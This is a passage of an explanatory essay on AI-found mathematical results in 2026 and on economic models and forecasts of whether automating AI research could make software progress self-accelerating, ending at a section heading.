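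Checking the rule takes a few minutes, but finding it by trial and error would have been nearly hopeless. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. A general rule of this size has three formulas with 120 adjustable coefficients each, and about 1,300 other quantities have to cancel exactly.

Mathematicians later worked out why it succeeds. The expression *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 is zero at 1, 2 and 3, and it can be factored as (*x* − 1)(*x*² − 5*x* + 6), (*x* − 2)(*x*² − 4*x* + 3) or (*x* − 3)(*x*² − 3*x* + 2). The product alone doesn't show which pair of factors it came from. But someone who knows roughly what the pair was can recover it, because a slight change to the factors moves each zero only slightly. (This ignores the option of doubling one factor and halving the other, which Tao rules out with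 an extra condition.) Multiplying the factors is therefore locally invertible, provided they share no zero, even though three pairs give the same product.

A pair of factors has five coefficients but the counterexample needs three inputs, so Tao imposes two conditions on the pairs. For one choice of the second condition, the remaining pairs turn out to form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao calls this a miracle and has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

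Most of the algebra here is more than a century old, so the AI did not need a new concept to find the rule. It may also have found the rule without this explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation, and people had to supply one.

### Colouring the plane

For almost 70 years, mathematicians knew only that it takes between four and seven colours to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding a set of 1,581 points that can't be coloured this way with only four colours. The obvious way to rule out five was to search for a bigger set.

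In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) admits to assuming that OpenAI's model had ruled out five colours this way. The model instead proved that if any five-colouring exists, then so does one that is "measurable" in a weak sense, which roughly means that the area each colour covers is well defined. It then proved that no five-colouring of that sort exists.

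Earlier work had shown that measurable colourings need at least five colours, but that result didn't apply to colourings that aren't measurable. Gasarch considers the link from measurable colourings to all colourings new, and calls this a clear case where searching had reached its limits and the model found a different approach. By that account, the link is a modest conceptual advance.

### An old trick settles VP ≠ VNP

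The determinant and the permanent both turn a square table of numbers into a single number. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. With *n* rows, both formulas add up the same *n*! products, except that the determinant subtracts half of them. Those minus signs let a computer find the determinant of a 20-row table in several thousand steps. The best known methods for the permanent need roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million for 20 rows and 10³⁰ for 100.

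In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Specialists call this conjecture VP ≠ VNP. They saw it as an easier problem to try before P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

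Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs about four hours apart on November 23, 2026. Anthropic's proof shows that, leaving out a constant, computing the permanent takes at least *n* to the power (log₂ *n*)^(1/3) steps. The exponent grows without limit, which is all the conjecture requires, but it grows slowly, from 2.7 when *n* is a million to 10 when *n* has about 300 digits. The true minimum may be far higher.

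In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases with a variant of a tool from the mathematician Volker Strassen. A standard argument about the rank of matrices settles one case, and diagonalization settles the other. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in 1891 to show that no list can contain every endless string of 0s and 1s. Taking the first digit of the first string, the second digit of the second and so on, and flipping each one, gives a new string that differs from every string on the list in at least one place.

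In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", and thinks both proofs prepare for it with a "highly nontrivial" step that compresses the computation. If either proof contains a new idea, it is probably in that step. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that people built largely to attack this question.

Other specialists were impressed but doubted that the methods would go much further. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the result went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP would still need new techniques. Fortnow agrees with Kanade because the proof applies only to calculations built from addition and multiplication, and ordinary programs can do more.

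Two companies' models reached similar proofs at almost the same time, which suggests the existing tools were enough for anyone who could combine them correctly. But the models presumably learned from much of the same literature, so this isn't strong evidence. The combination was also hard enough to find that people had missed it for over 40 years.

### Can other people use the ideas?

A concept changes a field only when other people understand it, and many AI proofs are very hard to read. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code without an explanatory paper. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with a simpler version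 of the problem and steered the search to a version in which two ideas might be combined. Claude then supplied an essential idea near the end of the proof.

Claude had less guidance in August, when an employee who was not a mathematician told it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. Claude raised the proven share to 67.2%, though Anthropic acknowledges that it drew on decades of human research. In October an AI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Experts have worked through that proof, and one of them called the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

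The best candidate for a completely new concept comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. For example, suppose a company wants to split its staff into two teams that separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A fast method from 1995 always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless P = NP.

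Proofs in this area often encode a possible solution as a long string, so that a checker can catch mistakes by reading only a few bits. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found that OpenAI's model had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reactions, including that the paper is unreadable without AI help and that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens". She also suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists, in which case the new code may turn out to be unnecessary.

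It may take years to find out which of these ideas are useful, as it may with ideas in human proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a student in 1985, then having no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition. He properly understood the result only years later, after working on a simpler proof.

People can sometimes adopt an AI's idea much faster. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network, which had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified.

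### Trying thousands of problems

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, covering 372 open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that the model solved under 10% of the problems it received, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. No mathematician could seriously attempt that many in a lifetime. Some of the problems the model solved may therefore be ones that the right expert would have solved if one had spent a few months on them.

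An earlier experiment fits this explanation better. By May 2025 a team had tried Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write and improve programs, on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and matched it on 36. A member of the team told Quanta Magazine that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of the results.

Neglect can't explain the most famous results, however. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns how many edges you have to follow to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another. On a cube, three are always enough. The original Hirsch conjecture held that *n* − *d* edges are always enough for a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions, which gives three for a cube. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape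 where getting between two corners can take 5% more edges. That left the polynomial version, which says that some fixed power of *n* and *d* is always enough, and researchers disagreed about whether it was true.

In November OpenAI's model showed that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. It also found a method for linear programming, a standard way of planning under constraints, that optimization researchers had sought for decades. Huiberts calls the two results the end of an era. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls the 16 "polymath" projects that ran between 2009 and 2021, in which mathematicians worked on problems together online. One project tried to settle this conjecture and failed. The volunteers had other jobs, so their failure is only weak evidence that the AI contributed more than extra labor.

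P versus NP remains unsolved. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to "many cavemen working together to get to the moon", because he thinks adding more workers won't help. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months or days, so Fortnow would have to be just as confident that people couldn't solve the problem in centuries. The reader's example is the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. A proof had to rule out every other arrangement, which must once have seemed impossible, but people eventually did it with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed the problem.

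The reader is right about people, who invent new techniques over the centuries and teach them to their successors. A thousand copies of a fixed model might not do the same unless the model can learn from what the copies find. But Fortnow has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he writes that he had failed to imagine it finding proofs itself within five years.

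### Has the rate of discovery risen?

Famous successes don't show whether a field as a whole is moving faster. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries. They used AI agents to collect the data, then checked whether each series got steeper around January 2026. They counted every discovery, with or without reported AI use, because AI can also help people who don't mention it.

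The clearest change was in computer security, where people report far more vulnerabilities than before. The last column below extends the 2026 figures to a full year.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
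| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly. Attacks can come months or years after a discovery, but the slower growth may also mean that many of the newly discovered vulnerabilities matter less. More serious categories generally grew more slowly too.

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though a preprint may not contain a significant discovery. On well-known lists of open problems, METR counted three that AI had helped solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture.

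The third group consisted of seven efforts to make algorithms more efficient, and METR saw no clear acceleration in any of them. They included the NanoGPT speedrun, a commercial solver for planning problems, a contest to compress Wikipedia text and the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Only one change to its code is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.

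METR suggests that people may have spent more money on finding vulnerabilities, AI may be better at some kinds of discovery, companies may hide their best algorithms, or some of the data may be poor. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for AI training methods but a weak one for Stockfish, because its developers share their work openly. Perhaps nobody has spent much on using AI to improve Stockfish.

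The mathematical part of the study went out of date within months. METR counted one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as solved. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

One of METR's seven algorithm series also changed abruptly. It tracks the exponent for how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Between 1990 and 2024 people lowered the record from 2.3755 to 2.3713. In October OpenAI's model reached 2.25, using what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) says this outcome had never occurred to its writer.

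### How far this carries over to AI research

The new exponent is a great mathematical result, but it probably won't make AI cheaper or advance AI research. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, but earlier record-setting methods save work only on matrices far larger than anyone uses, and nobody has shown that the new method is different.

The mathematical results weaken the argument that language models can't go beyond what people already know, but they don't show that an AI could do the same in a field where feedback is expensive. OpenAI could tolerate a success rate below 10% because a failed proof uses only the computing needed to write and check it. Suppose an AI lab had 4,000 ideas, of which 400 would work. At 500 experiments a year, testing each idea once would take eight years. If one in 20 of the bad ideas passed its test by luck, the lab would also adopt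 180 changes that did nothing. AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for deciding whether a change that helps a small model will also help a large one.

Alpöge used Fable 5 to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. A month later, the same model won Prime Intellect's contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, but only by combining and tuning known methods. The conditions differed, since mathematicians posed the question in July and Fable 5 worked alone in August. The contest also rewarded small, safe gains, while disproving the conjecture required a complete counterexample.

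METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could finish projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker on other projects. Some AI research is easy to verify, because a computer can quickly test whether rewritten code gives the same answers in less time. In 2025, AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Google's Gemini models 23% faster. That cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because the calculation took up about a twentieth of it.

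## Could the improvements become self-sustaining?

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which made its own successor slightly cheaper to build. If AI did all of a company's research, every improvement in its software would help produce the next one. Progress might then keep accelerating with no extra chips or staff, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Or it might slow down, because each improvement takes more work to find than the last.

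### When does progress speed up by itself?

The standard economic model of research, applied to AI software, gives the growth rate as

*g* = δ × *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *A* is how good the software is, *R* is the amount of research effort and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. As before, the exponent λ allows for duplicated work. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. The better the software already is, the more research it takes to improve it by another 1%.

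While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this comparison as the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. During steady growth, *r* is also the number of times software doubles when total research doubles, so people can estimate it from past data.

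Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AIs that each write one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. What happens next depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling grows.

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
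|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, *r* is about 0.63 and progress slows. If it grows by half, *r* is about 1.7, and infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months if nothing else limited progress.

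Progress can still be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in under a year before progress becomes much slower.

### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

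The figure for chips implies a high *r*, although it sounds discouraging. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so *r* was about five. Davidson has separately estimated an *r* of about seven for computer hardware in general and five for the chips used in AI, though these may be too high. If chips had done the research on their own successors, and companies could have replaced old chips as easily as software, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find.

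### Estimates from different fields

Most estimates of *r* for software compare how fast algorithms became more efficient with how fast research on them grew. The table includes several Epoch AI estimates that Eth and Davidson collected, and later ones by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Estimate of *r* | Range | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI |
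| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | not given | Eth and Davidson |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but not by enough to give confidence in the method. The last estimate, four, is especially rough. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's annual efficiency gain of 28% by the annual growth in the numbers of American programmers and computer-science graduates, about 7%. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

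All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more and more computing power. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose number of chips stays fixed.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts with Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjusts it step by step.

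| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also lets a company build better AI | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for ideas that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| The easier ideas run out before full automation, around 2030 | 1.2 |

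Their final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, and they think *r* is more likely than not to be above 1. The adjustments are reasonable, but several are close to guesses, and any of the larger ones could move the estimate to the other side of 1.

### The first jump in speed

The value of *r* determines what happens after AI takes over the research, but the takeover itself would already speed up progress. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, as in the interviews with five AI researchers. They estimate that software would then progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

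Davidson and Houlden calculate the effects of faster thinking and more copies separately. Under their median assumptions about duplicated work and limited chips, thinking 30 times as fast makes software progress 5.5 times as fast, while having 30 times as many copies makes it only 2.8 times as fast. Both changes together make it about 15 times as fast. They chose a lower median estimate, partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

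After this jump, progress accelerates only mildly in their median case, with each doubling taking about 97% as long as the one before. They also assume that *r* falls steadily towards zero as software approaches a limit, which they place 6 to 16 years' worth of progress away at the recent pace. With an 11-year limit, an *r* that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after less than two years' worth of progress. Most of the extra speed in this case comes from the jump, so a company that knew the correct value of *r* would still lack much of what it wants to know.

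Training new models could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, a long wait if the software doubles every few weeks. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Training time would then delay an explosion but need not prevent it, as long as the runs kept getting shorter.

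### Counting better researchers as extra ones

These models measure quality and quantity on the same scale. If a new AI system does better work than the old one, Eth and Davidson count how many extra copies of the old system would have been equally useful.

The result depends heavily on this conversion. Davidson and Houlden raise *r* from 1.4 to 2.8 by assuming that training a model with twice the effective compute is worth two doublings in the number of copies, or four times as many. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If the better model were worth only one doubling, the remaining steps would bring *r* to 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down after the first jump. Such conversions are uncertain. Davidson gives two estimates of how much a tenfold gain in training compute speeds up research, 2.2 times and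 four times.

There may also be no fair conversion. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. The models also put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so in them a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill think that even infinitely many Alec Radfords couldn't do that, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

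### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli avoids part of this problem by splitting AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires both to grow fast enough, and extra growth in one can't make up for too little growth in the other.

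Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers, AI can do half of all research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Even if AI became infinitely efficient, research output would be only about six times what the 1,000 people could produce alone, because they would still have to do the other half of the tasks. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

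Now suppose AI learns to do more and more tasks but gets no more efficient. The company still has the equivalent of at most 5,000 researchers, since the same chips have to cover a wider range of work. That is a large one-time gain, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so a workforce that never grows makes slower and slower progress.

Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability is easy to confuse with the one between speed and quality. The model usefully separates what AI can do from what it can't, but it doesn't separate faster thinking from better thinking. An AI counts as more efficient, not more capable, if it writes better code for the same cost, thinks faster on the same chips, or chooses experiments better than any human does. Quality and quantity are therefore still interchangeable within each task. In the model, a large enough crowd of first-year students could match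 Radford at choosing a research direction, as long as they could do the task at all.

### Working out the two returns

Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate a version of *r* for each condition. The yearly growth rates below use natural logarithms, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.

| Input | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.92 | The same computing power does 2.5 times as much each year |
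| Growth in research effort | 0.86 | Leading AI companies have 2.4 times as many staff each year |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | The length of task AI can do doubles every 131 days |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | Larger training runs account for the rest |
| Task-length index | 1.31 | Each doubling of the time horizon removes 60% of the remaining human-only work |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | Tasks can only partly make up for one another |

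The return for efficiency is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Doubling total research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress going at the same rate.

The calculation for capability is longer, because nobody has a full list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Software alone lengthens the time horizon by 0.46 × 1.93 = 0.89 a year. Multiplying that by the task-length index gives 1.16, the rate at which the human-only share of the work shrinks. Dividing that by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives about 2.98, the growth in the ceiling that human-only work puts on research. Dividing that by the growth in research effort gives about 3.47, or 3.45 in Tadepalli's own calculation.

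That is well above 1, but the task-length index depends on only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had also included tasks of one to four hours, the index would be 0.52 and the return about 1.4. The return would also be about 1.4 if tasks couldn't make up for one another at all (σ = 0). With both changes, it would be about 0.5, and the condition would fail. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, so AI may be taking over real research more slowly than its time horizon suggests.

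The efficiency figure has less room for error. It is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on one based on the falling price of getting the same score on a test of graduate-level science. That estimate alone would give a return of about 1.4. The lowest estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues' work on the Transformer, would give about 0.1. It counts only gains that are equally large at every scale, which matters because part of the measured progress came from training ever larger models, and a company with fixed chips could not keep doing that.

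Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random, 200,000 times, from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and the data are too noisy for a precise probability even if the model is right.

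The simulation is more useful for finding out which input matters most, which is the growth rate of efficiency. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. Knowing this growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together.

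If a company already had human-level research AI, no human-only work would be left to hold research back, and Tadepalli's equations would reduce to the efficiency condition alone. But the model assumes that people always do some of the work, and Tadepalli says it is unsuited to full automation. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which may be the more serious limit.

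### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that, before considering the evidence, growth as extreme as an intelligence explosion is unlikely, and that supporters of the idea need much stronger evidence than they have. He doesn't claim it is physically impossible. In 1960, researchers published a model in which the world's population would reach infinity in 2026. The population grew quickly from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then its growth slowed. A 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion by the end of the century.

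Thorstad thinks philosophers have mostly shown that growth could be fast for a short time. To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also says Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom argued that the first software copy of a human brain would be easy to improve. Thorstad accepts that the first few improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to continue all the way to superintelligence.

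He also lists several things that could slow growth, including ideas getting harder to find. The example of chips shows that this alone doesn't determine whether growth slows, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already account for it. A single bottleneck might slow growth more, because of Amdahl's law. Physical limits could also stop growth, as they are doing with transistors, which are now only about ten atoms wide.

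Thorstad suspects that some important algorithms are already close to the best possible, because people have worked on them for so long. Matrix multiplication offers evidence for and against this. OpenAI found a new exponent, which showed far more room for improvement than decades of human work had suggested, but later proved that no further improvement is possible.

His last objection is that in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has grown only linearly. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good reason to be suspicious of claims about intelligence growing a thousandfold, but it matters less for the models above, which measure how much research AI can do. The pattern also depends on the scale used to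 measure performance. Chess ratings measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by a constant factor.

### The reply to Thorstad

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), responds to critics such as Thorstad in two ways. First, it distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. In Eth and Davidson's case with *r* at 0.7, for example, progress never accelerates after the first jump, but a 30-fold improvement in a year might still overwhelm a company or a government. Second, the paper defends the strong version with evidence about past growth in machine learning and a new mathematical model.

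I. J. Good's argument needed machines to keep getting better at designing machines, and the new model similarly needs the number of AI researchers to grow in proportion to effective compute. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that copies of an AI don't bring different ideas and backgrounds, as new hires do. Kirk-Giannini replied with an imaginary researcher called Ava. If a company could duplicate her, the copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people. The reader agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but thought a company staffed entirely by them would be "a literal groupthink factory".

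Both points are plausible, and much depends again on whether the copies can keep learning. Copies that learned from different projects would become less alike over time. If the copies couldn't keep learning, a company would get less from its millionth copy than Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume.

### Can experiments settle it?

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from models and past data, including their own. They measured research on language models by counting papers in that field, but language models also use ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer depends on a method of connecting layers that owes much to computer vision. Their only measure of progress was an average growth rate, which doesn't show how growth changed from year to year. The economic model they used was designed for whole economies, where researchers and productivity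 increase by a few percent a year, and it may not work when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

Limits on computing power could reverse this result. In a second calculation, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and spending on computing instead of papers. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If a company's chips stay fixed, only the remaining third can grow, so they divided *r* by three. This lowered their estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates also fell below 1. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate only from 4 to 3 to account for the same problem. If they had also divided by three, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

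Even this deduction assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If it can't, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two results, no value of *r* would be high enough to make the improvements self-sustaining.

Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment to test these assumptions. The first would train models with different combinations of old and new methods and data to find out how much progress came from data, as Patel and Han later did with small models. The second is a randomised test of computing power, much like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe. The third would check how often an improvement found on a small model still works on a large one. If it usually does, a company with a fixed number of chips could keep making progress by running many small experiments.

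They don't expect experiments to resolve everything. One reader doubted that experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and suggested studying the weaknesses, such as difficulty learning from few examples, that prevent AI from doing particular research tasks. The most informative experiments would also need enough chips for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Those companies could already publish better figures for efficiency, the most important number in Tadepalli's model, but Anthropic keeps its figures secret.

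## How long do forecasters expect the step to take?

The best figures are still secret, so forecasters have to estimate the length of the step from public data, small surveys and their own judgement. Most published forecasts only cover when AI will first match human researchers. For example, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't cover the step after that, because the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill.

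The two forecasts can change separately. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company could reach that milestone earlier than he expected and still take just as long to progress beyond it.

The median time between two milestones can differ from the gap between their median dates. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland gave a median of about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for an AI that at least equals top experts at virtually all mental work. Those dates are about three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was about 1.25 years.

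For example, suppose human-level AI arrives in 2, 6 or 15 years, the next step takes 6 months, 1 year or 8 years, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The median arrival is 6 years away and the median step takes 1 year, but the median date for finishing both is 10 years away, because a long delay in either part makes the total long.

### AI 2027's milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the most detailed forecast of how long the step will take in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027. They assume that a company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and then gets no more computing power for training. For each later milestone, they estimate how many years people would need to reach it without AI's help, then divide by how much AI would speed up the work.

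| Milestone | Ability | Assumed speed-up of software progress | Years of human work to the next milestone | Forecast time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Equals the company's best coder | 5 times | 4 | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Equals the best human AI researcher | 25 times | 19 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far exceeds the best human AI researcher | 250 times | 95 | 2 months |
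| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceeds the best human at every kind of mental work | 2,000 times | – | – |

At each of the first three milestones, the company can also run 30 times as many AIs as it has human researchers, and each AI finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. The AIs at the second milestone are therefore superhuman only in speed and numbers, while those at the third must also think better. A third-milestone AI is ahead of the best researcher by twice as many doublings as the best researcher is ahead of the median. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), the AI's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings).

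Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an AI equal to the company's median researcher to appear up to three months before the superhuman coder. They expect the superintelligent researcher in November 2027, so the step from human-level to clearly superhuman research would take about 8 to 11 months. Their 80% range for the superintelligent researcher runs from May 2027 to 2034.

The first gap depends partly on whether the AI needs a conceptual advance. The forecasters give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the whole research job, and a 55% chance that it needs new training tasks. Those would take people about two years if the training needs little computing power and five if it needs much more. In the remaining 30% of cases, the company must solve a scientific problem, such as how to learn from fewer examples. The forecasters expect this to take about five years too, because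 AI researchers have overcome many similar barriers within a decade. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the comparison leaves out the barriers they haven't overcome.

### One gap worked through

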